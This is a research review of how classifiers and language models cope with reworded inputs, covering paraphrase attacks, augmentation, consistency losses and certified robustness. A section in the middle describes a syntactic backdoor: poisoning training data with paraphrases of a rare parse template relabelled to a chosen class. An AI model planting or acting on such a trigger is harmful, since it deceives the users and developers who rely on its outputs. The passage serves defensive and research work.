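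Even after the researchers added adversarial examples to the training data, the classifiers labeled only 48% to 67% of the paraphrases correctly, compared with at least 87% of ordinary tweets. This gap also suggests that the paraphrases did not always keep the original sentiment.

The study checked meaning only with automatic similarity scores, which don't seem to work well for these texts. The paraphrases had an average similarity of 61% under the Universal Sentence Encoder, but tweets in which the attack had replaced conjunctions had only 50% to 52%. A measure that scores a tweet with a few changed conjunctions lower than a completely rewritten one can't show that the rewrite keeps the original meaning. The 76-point drop is therefore weak evidence about robustness until people relabel the paraphrases.

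### A smaller drop in Bangla

A similar test in Bangla gave a more plausible result. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attacked a BanglaBERT classifier that labels social media posts as positive, negative or neutral. They gave a paraphrasing model one attempt per post. Among posts the classifier had originally labelled correctly, paraphrasing changed the label for 12.8% of 304 posts from an outside dataset and 13.4% of 344 posts from the dataset the classifier was trained on. Back-translation through English changed 17.8% and 13.9%, respectively.

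Many of these posts were probably borderline cases. Across all the attacks, when the label changed, the classifier's confidence in its new answer averaged only about 51%. When the label stayed the same, confidence averaged 77% before the attack and 75% after.

Some of the changes in prediction were also correct. Ahmed and colleagues point out that one of the successful paraphrases they print altered the meaning of the post. They required a minimum similarity score but did not have anyone relabel the paraphrases, and they note that the score can be too high for very short texts.

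They then compared five models, but only after adversarial training. Paraphrasing still changed 9.2% of the correct answers from MuRIL, which was trained on several Indian languages, and 18.9% of those from BanglishBERT, which specialises in Bangla and Bangla mixed with English. Training a model specifically for a language therefore didn't make it more robust to rewording in that language. Without the same figures from before adversarial training, we can't tell how much that training helped.

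### Sentence form as a cue

Some sensitivity to rewording may come from models using the form of a sentence as a clue to its answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech. They call such a sequence a syntactic template. Unlike the parse templates used by SCPN, it lists each word's part of speech and has no nested phrases.

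They hypothesize that models learn links between templates and domains, or subject areas. If geography questions often have a certain form in the training data, a model may take that form as a cue to name a place. They define a template as a misleading cue if it is much more common in one domain than in the data as a whole.

They trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia to test whether models can learn this. Each type of fact, such as the country of a city or the genre of a book, had its own template. They then tested each fact with its usual template (in-domain) and with another type's template (cross-domain). Each cell gives the in-domain accuracy, then the cross-domain accuracy.

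| Wording | 1B parameters | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording from training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Same template, synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Same template, antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Same template, random words | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different form | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

The models did equally well in-domain whether the new words were synonyms or antonyms, so they hardly depended on what those words meant. Jia and Liang found the same overstability in reading comprehension models. The models were also oversensitive, because a paraphrase with a different form lowered their in-domain accuracy. Larger models handled these paraphrases better, but not when the template came from another domain.

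The Paris example may not be typical. When the words were random, accuracy was at most 24% in-domain, so nonsense sentences with the right form usually didn't produce the right answer.

The experiment's design also encouraged the models to rely on form. To remove other clues, the researchers made every template a neutral statement that one thing is related to another. For example, a statement that Paris has an established relationship with something doesn't specify whether the answer should be a country or a continent. The models could infer the type of answer only from the name and the form of the sentence, so it was reasonable for them to use the form. The experiment shows that a model can learn this cue, but not that it uses form instead of meaning when the meaning is clear.

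Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in finished models, using instructions from FlanV2, a public training collection. On a sentiment task, accuracy with synonyms was much higher in-domain than cross-domain for OLMo 2 7B (85% versus 48%) and GPT-4o (69% versus 36%), while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether these models were trained on FlanV2. The researchers didn't test reasoning models.

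Another problem with this second test is that the researchers defined "in-domain" templates, for each text, as those with which the model answered correctly. Suppose a model classifies a review correctly with one instruction and incorrectly with another. Replacing a few words in each instruction with synonyms will probably leave both answers the same, so the in-domain templates will still score higher. This would happen whatever caused the original difference, including a single confusing word in the second instruction. The gap is evidence that the models are sensitive to wording, but only weak evidence that syntax is responsible.

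Shaib and colleagues also found that changes in form can affect behaviour that developers add through safety training, such as refusing harmful requests.

### Syntax as a hidden trigger

An attacker can also deliberately train a model to associate a sentence form with an answer. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model works normally unless its input contains a trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker has chosen. Earlier attacks on text mostly inserted extra words as triggers, which defenders could easily find. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed using a sentence's syntax as the trigger instead.

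In the backdoor procedure that later studies describe, the attacker chooses a target label and a parse template that is rare in ordinary text, such as `S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.)`, the form of "When the time comes, you'll be a great thief". SCPN then paraphrases some of the training sentences to fit the template, and the attacker changes their labels to the target. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) altered 10% of the examples that originally had other labels. A model trained on this data learns to give the target label to sentences with that form. Because the template is rare, ordinary users are less likely to trigger the backdoor by accident.

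The attacker creates this weakness during training, whereas the other attacks target finished models. This attack also gives more direct evidence than the FlanV2 test that a model can use form as a cue, because the researchers control which sentences have the form and which label goes with it. But the cue may not be purely syntactic. Sentences with this template often begin with words such as "when" or "if", and SCPN's paraphrases share stylistic features, so a model could learn either of these cues instead.

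Researchers still use the attack to test defences. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) includes it among attacks that are hard to detect, because it inserts no word that a filter could remove.

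## Training models on rewritten sentences

To correct oversensitivity, developers usually paraphrase the training examples, give each paraphrase the label of its original, and retrain the model on both. An attacker creating a syntactic backdoor also adds paraphrases to the training data, but with false labels.

In fixed augmentation, the developer makes the rewrites once, before training starts. In adversarial training, a search looks for new rewrites that fool the model as it changes. Let L be the loss, f_θ the model with parameters θ, and P(*x*) the set of acceptable rewrites of *x*. Fixed augmentation minimises the average of

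L(f_θ(*x*), *y*) + L(f_θ(*x′*), *y*)

for rewrites *x′* that stay the same throughout. Adversarial training minimises the average of

max_{*x′* ∈ P(*x*)} L(f_θ(*x′*), *y*)

The worst rewrite depends on the model's parameters θ, so the search has to be repeated as training changes them. At SPARTA's 3,200 queries per text, one pass through 100,000 training sentences would take 320 million queries.

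Researchers sometimes also use "adversarial training" to mean training on a fixed set of rewrites. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) applies the term to training a detector of harmful instructions hidden in documents. A language model rewrites each instruction three times in each of seven styles, and every training run uses the same rewrites, regardless of the detector's mistakes.

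### Training and testing on the same rewrites

Iyyer and colleagues paraphrased the SST and SICK training sentences with the templates from their attack, then retrained the classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained their models on examples made with the replacement rules that at least 20 of their 26 experts accepted.

| Added to the training data | Task | Failures on rewrites, before → after | Ordinary accuracy, before → after |
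|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN paraphrases | Sentiment (SST) | 41.8% → 31.4% | 83.1% → 83.0% |
| SCPN paraphrases | Entailment (SICK) | 33.8% → 19.8% | 82.1% → 82.7% |
| Back-translations | Sentiment (SST) | 20.2% → 20.0% | 83.1% → 82.3% |
| Back-translations | Entailment (SICK) | 20.4% → 11.2% | 82.1% → 82.0% |
| Rewrites from 4 rules | Questions about images | 12.6% → 1.4% | 55.6% → 54.3% |
| Rewrites from 16 rules | Sentiment | 12.6% → 3.4% | 77.9% → 78.7% |

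For the paraphrases, failure is measured as the break rate with up to ten rewrites per example. For the rules, a failure is a wrong answer to a rewritten input when the model answered the original correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the small changes in ordinary accuracy to the randomness of retraining.

Iyyer and colleagues suggest that training on back-translations did not lower the break rate on SST because the paraphrases vary too little in structure. But the same method nearly halved the break rate on SICK, so lack of variety can't be the only factor. SICK's sentences are short and simple, and back-translation may mostly make a few typical word changes to them.

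Both experiments overstate how well training on rewritten sentences works, because the rewrites in the test come from the same source as those in the training data. A classifier trained on SCPN's output can learn patterns specific to SCPN, such as the words it uses most and its typical errors. Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only the templates they used. A stricter test would train a classifier on SCPN's paraphrases and measure its failures on back-translations or human-written paraphrases.

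Some of the training paraphrases probably also have the wrong label, since readers gave a different label to almost a quarter of SCPN's successful attacks. A classifier trained on mislabeled paraphrases learns to keep its answer when the answer should change, which lowers the break rate and so looks like an improvement.

The replacement rules used in training are exactly the ones used in the test. An image model trained on "Which color is the jet?" should cope with "which" in new questions, but it may still fail on "What is the jet's color?" The models hadn't just memorised sentences, since the test inputs were new. The sentiment classifier was trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and tested on sentences from IMDB. This is a fair test for a developer who wants to fix a known list of bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues could have checked whether the models had become more robust in general by rerunning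 their search on the retrained models and counting the new rules it found, but they don't report doing so.

*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) also tests detectors on rewrites slightly different from those in their training data. The detectors did much worse on paraphrased text if they had trained only on unaltered text. Those trained on text paraphrased once remained effective on a harder test set that included text paraphrased twice, and adding the harder examples to the training data helped little more. This is modest evidence of transfer, because text paraphrased twice is still close to text paraphrased once.

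### Inversions and passives

A more demanding test uses sentence structures that the added examples don't contain. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, added small sets of rewritten sentences to the MNLI entailment data and tested BERT on HANS. They investigated why BERT predicts that "The actor saw the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer saw the actor". Either BERT doesn't represent the difference between these sentences well enough, or it does but has seen too few training examples that require using that difference. If the second explanation is right, a few examples of one structure should also help with others.

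They compared two transformations, here applied to "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos":

- Inversion swaps the subject and the object, giving "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The original does not entail this sentence.
- Passivisation gives "16 El Grecos are contained by the small collection", which the original entails. A second version, "This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos", is not entailed.

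Training on inversions transferred to HANS much better than training on passives. On HANS pairs that share all their words but aren't entailments, BERT's accuracy was 28% without extra data. Adding 1,215 inversions to MNLI's 297,000 examples raised it to 73%, and adding only 405 raised it to 71%. With 1,215 passives, accuracy was 31%, and the smaller sets of passives reached 43% at best. Even on passive sentences, the large set of inversions helped more than the large set of passives (13% against 1%). Min and colleagues suggest that passives may teach the model to attend to word order only when a word such as "by" is present.

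Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout, but on HANS, BERT also began to reject correct inferences. The table compares training with no extra data to training with 1,215 added inversions.

| Type of HANS pair | Accuracy when not entailed | Accuracy when entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% |
| Relative clauses | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% |
| Conjunctions | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% |
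| Passives | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% |
| Hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | 5% → 23% | 99% → 85% |
| Hypothesis is a complete phrase of the premise | 13% → 18% | 99% → 97% |

A model that merely answered "not entailed" more often would gain in the middle column and lose about as much in the last one. For prepositional phrases and relative clauses, the gains are far larger than the losses, so BERT became better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. For unbroken stretches, the gain of 18 points and the loss of 14 nearly cancel out. Passives got worse, with the retrained model rejecting 33% of the correct inferences and only 13% of the incorrect ones. Overall accuracy on HANS rose only from 57% to 62%.

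Some labels were also wrong, because the program didn't skip verbs such as "meet", and sentences with these verbs are usually still true when inverted. These errors didn't hurt accuracy on MNLI.

Inversion, the successful transformation, keeps a sentence's words but changes its meaning and label, so it isn't a paraphrase. Training on inverted sentences counters overstability, which is a model's failure to detect changes in meaning. Paraphrases with unchanged labels can't do this, because they only train a model to ignore differences. A developer who wants a model to give consistent answers when a sentence is reworded but still detect changes in meaning needs both kinds of examples.

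### Penalising different answers

Augmentation trains a model on each wording separately. A consistency loss compares the model's outputs for two wordings and penalises the difference. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used one on MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. For one X-ray, it gave "yes" a probability of more than 99.9% when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" and only 35% when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" (These figures follow from the published scores for "yes" and "no".)

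If *p* and *p′* are the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" under the two wordings, the consistency loss is

½ [ KL(*p* ‖ *p′*) + KL(*p′* ‖ *p*) ]

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained with this loss alone, the model learned to answer "yes" to everything, which is perfectly consistent and no more accurate than chance. They therefore added a second term that penalises wrong answers to either wording:

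−λ [ log *p*(*y*) + log *p′*(*y*) ]

With both terms, the share of questions on which a paraphrase changed the answer fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, or from about 23 to 7 of 158 questions. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. On a second collection of chest X-rays, changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. The second term alone amounts to ordinary augmentation, so the results don't show how much the consistency term contributes.

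*reWordBench* does make that comparison, for reward models. Its augmented model learns to give both an answer *y* and its paraphrase *ỹ* the human score *s*. Its regularised model minimises

(RM(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + α (RM(*x*, *y*) − RM(*x*, *ỹ*))²

where RM(*x*, *y*) is the model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and α is 10. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on original texts, then on texts that the researchers had transformed in up to 28 ways, including misspellings and added quotation marks.

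| Type of prompt | Standard training | Augmentation | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty gives the smallest drop in accuracy in every row, but part of the improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original texts. On difficult chat, the drop shrinks from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and the lower starting accuracy accounts for slightly more than half of that change. On safety prompts, the penalised model is worse than the standard one both before and after the transformations.

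The gains also extended to transformations other than paraphrase. On reasoning prompts, the penalty reduced the average damage from these transformations, even though the drop under paraphrase grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5 points. Perhaps the penalty makes the scores less sensitive to the text in general, which would also explain the losses on original texts. Despite these losses, when the model trained with the penalty picked the best of 64 answers from a language model, a judge model usually preferred its choices to those of the standard reward model.

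*RoParQ* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on paraphrased questions and raised its consistency score from 2.186 to 2.629. The score depends on how much accuracy varies from one set of wordings to another, so it can miss sensitivity to wording within each question. The hypothetical Model B, which gets one wording of every question wrong, would appear perfectly consistent if its errors were spread evenly over the sets.

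### Protection against other attacks

*reWordBench* applies the same transformations to every model. An attacker who searches for a model's weaknesses is harder to resist. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that training on paraphrases gives little protection against such an attacker. They tested retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which rank those passages; and reward models. All three score texts, so an attack succeeds if it makes the model give a bad text too high a score.

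Their paraphrase training penalises the squared difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase, much like the penalty in *reWordBench*. They compared it with four other methods, which train respectively on simple character and word edits, token swaps chosen with gradients, shifted word vectors, and texts with inserted content. A combined method uses these four but no paraphrases. The upper half of the table shows the average number of steps a search needed to succeed with simple edits, counting a failed search as 512. The lower half shows how often an unrelated sentence raised the score of a good text.

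| | No extra training | Paraphrases | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, retriever | 63 | 62 | 163 |
| Steps, reranker | 122 | 114 | 273 |
| Steps, reward model | 98 | 128 | 276 |
| Inserted sentence, retriever | 31.2% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Inserted sentence, reranker | 21.1% | 21.1% | 0.3% |
| Inserted sentence, reward model | 2.3% | 2.2% | 0.03% |

Paraphrase training made the reward model somewhat harder to attack but barely helped the other two. The comparison is uneven, though, because the combined method included training on the kinds of attack in the table. Tamber and colleagues didn't test any paraphrase attacks, so their study doesn't show whether paraphrase training works against them.

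Training on other kinds of attack also transferred poorly. Training the reranker on simple edits raised the number of steps needed to attack it with such edits from 122 to 270, but attacks that inserted sentences then succeeded slightly more often, 23.0% of the time. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated the weakness to them, even when the test used new sentences, but made the reranker a little easier to attack with edits. Combining several kinds of training examples seems better than making one kind stronger.

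### Searching for failures during training

Some recent methods are designed to make the added paraphrases harder. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a paraphraser to rewrite factual questions so that another model gets them wrong. In the first stage, the paraphraser is rewarded for keeping the meaning and for differing from its other attempts. In the second, it is rewarded only if the answering model also makes a factual error. DeepSeek-V3 judges whether the meaning is the same, and a paraphrase that fails this check gets no reward.

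The larger of their two paraphrasers learned from the errors of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, but its paraphrased questions also caused errors in other models. A single paraphrase caused GPT-5 to err on 9.9% of the questions it had answered correctly from one dataset, and at least one of five paraphrases did so on 26.0%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3 checked whether the paraphrases preserved meaning in both training and testing, so the paraphraser may have learned to exploit changes of meaning that DeepSeek-V3 overlooks.

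Yu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on these paraphrases improved accuracy on reworded questions. This is a step towards adversarial training, but the paraphraser learns from a fixed model. In full adversarial training, it would keep learning from the model as that model trained on its questions.

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, run a full loop but avoid writing paraphrases. They shift the model's internal representation of a request by a vector δ and treat the result as a "continuous paraphrase". With the model fixed, an inner loop looks for the largest shift that satisfies

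|J_δ − J₀| ≤ ε

where J₀ and J_δ are the model's losses on the desired answer without and with the shift. An outer loop then keeps δ fixed and trains the model to give the desired answer anyway.

The researchers chose large shifts because the paraphrases that Llama-2-13b-chat handled worst tended to lie farther from the original in its internal representation, though the correlation between distance and loss of quality was only 0.36. They tested the method on 100 requests, each with ten paraphrases that people had checked. They scored each request by the wording on which the model's answer compared worst with GPT-4's. On this measure, their method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.5 to 4 percentage points.

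The constraint may limit the gain. To preserve meaning, the inner loop excludes shifts that raise the loss a lot, on the assumption that a faithful paraphrase wouldn't. But a faithful paraphrase does raise the loss a lot when it makes the model fail, so the model trains mainly on shifts it already handles fairly well.

### Paraphrasing the input

A developer who can't retrain a model can instead have a second model paraphrase each text before it reaches the classifier, to try to remove the wording that the attack depends on. Sultana and colleagues tried this on spam, hate speech and other texts that they had used language models to disguise. When given the prompt that earlier work recommended, GPT-4o replied with a sentence about the date of its training data instead of a paraphrase, but a simpler instruction solved the problem.

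Paraphrasing inputs works well as a defence against attacks that depend on exact characters or tokens, since few of those survive a rewrite. It is less reliable against fluent paraphrases, because another paraphrase may keep the misleading structure. If the attack removed the offensive content, no paraphraser can restore it. The defence also rewords every ordinary input, and some of those rewrites will cause new errors, so a fair test has to include ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows about the defence can include the paraphraser in the search for adversarial sentences.

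Using several paraphrases at once is safer. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports that models often answer a question correctly under only some wordings, and that letting a model paraphrase the question itself helps it answer correctly more reliably. For Model B, a majority vote over any three wordings is always correct, because at most one vote is wrong. Voting can't help with a question that a model gets wrong in every wording. It also multiplies the computation needed for each answer, which Fu and Barez object to in such methods.

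### Why guarantees don't extend to free paraphrase

Neither training nor voting can rule out that some untried wording breaks the model. Certified robustness aims to prove that no change from a given set alters the model's answer. For word substitutions, this set is easy to define because each word has a list of permitted replacements.

A simple classifier might add up a score for each word and call a review positive if the total is above zero. In "good movie", "good" scores 2.0 and its only permitted replacement, "decent", scores 0.6. "Movie" scores 0 and its only permitted replacement, "film", scores −0.2. The lowest possible total is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so no combination can turn the prediction negative. A text of 20 words with eight options each has 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, versions, but proving that they all stay positive requires only the lowest score at each position. For a neural network,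 a program can similarly calculate a range of possible values at each position and pass these ranges through the layers, although they become less precise as they pass through.

Free paraphrase doesn't keep words in fixed positions. "In watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" moves most of the words in the original, and other paraphrases add or drop words. There is also no complete list of a sentence's paraphrases, and no program can reliably decide whether a given sentence is one of them.

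An alternative is to prove that the model's answer stays the same for every vector within a certain distance of the sentence's vector. But this region can include sentences with other meanings and exclude faithful paraphrases. Similarly, Fu and Barez point out that training with shifts of limited size doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same. They also found that the most harmful paraphrases tend to lie far from the original sentence, which makes a small region even less useful, while a large one would include more sentences whose correct answer is different.

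Even for word lists, the value of a guarantee depends on which replacements the list allows. If "baffling" can replace "riveting", as TextFooler allowed, the proof may show that the classifier still labels a review positive after the change has made it no longer positive. A developer can also check any finite set of paraphrases exactly by running the model on all of them, but the result holds only for those sentences.
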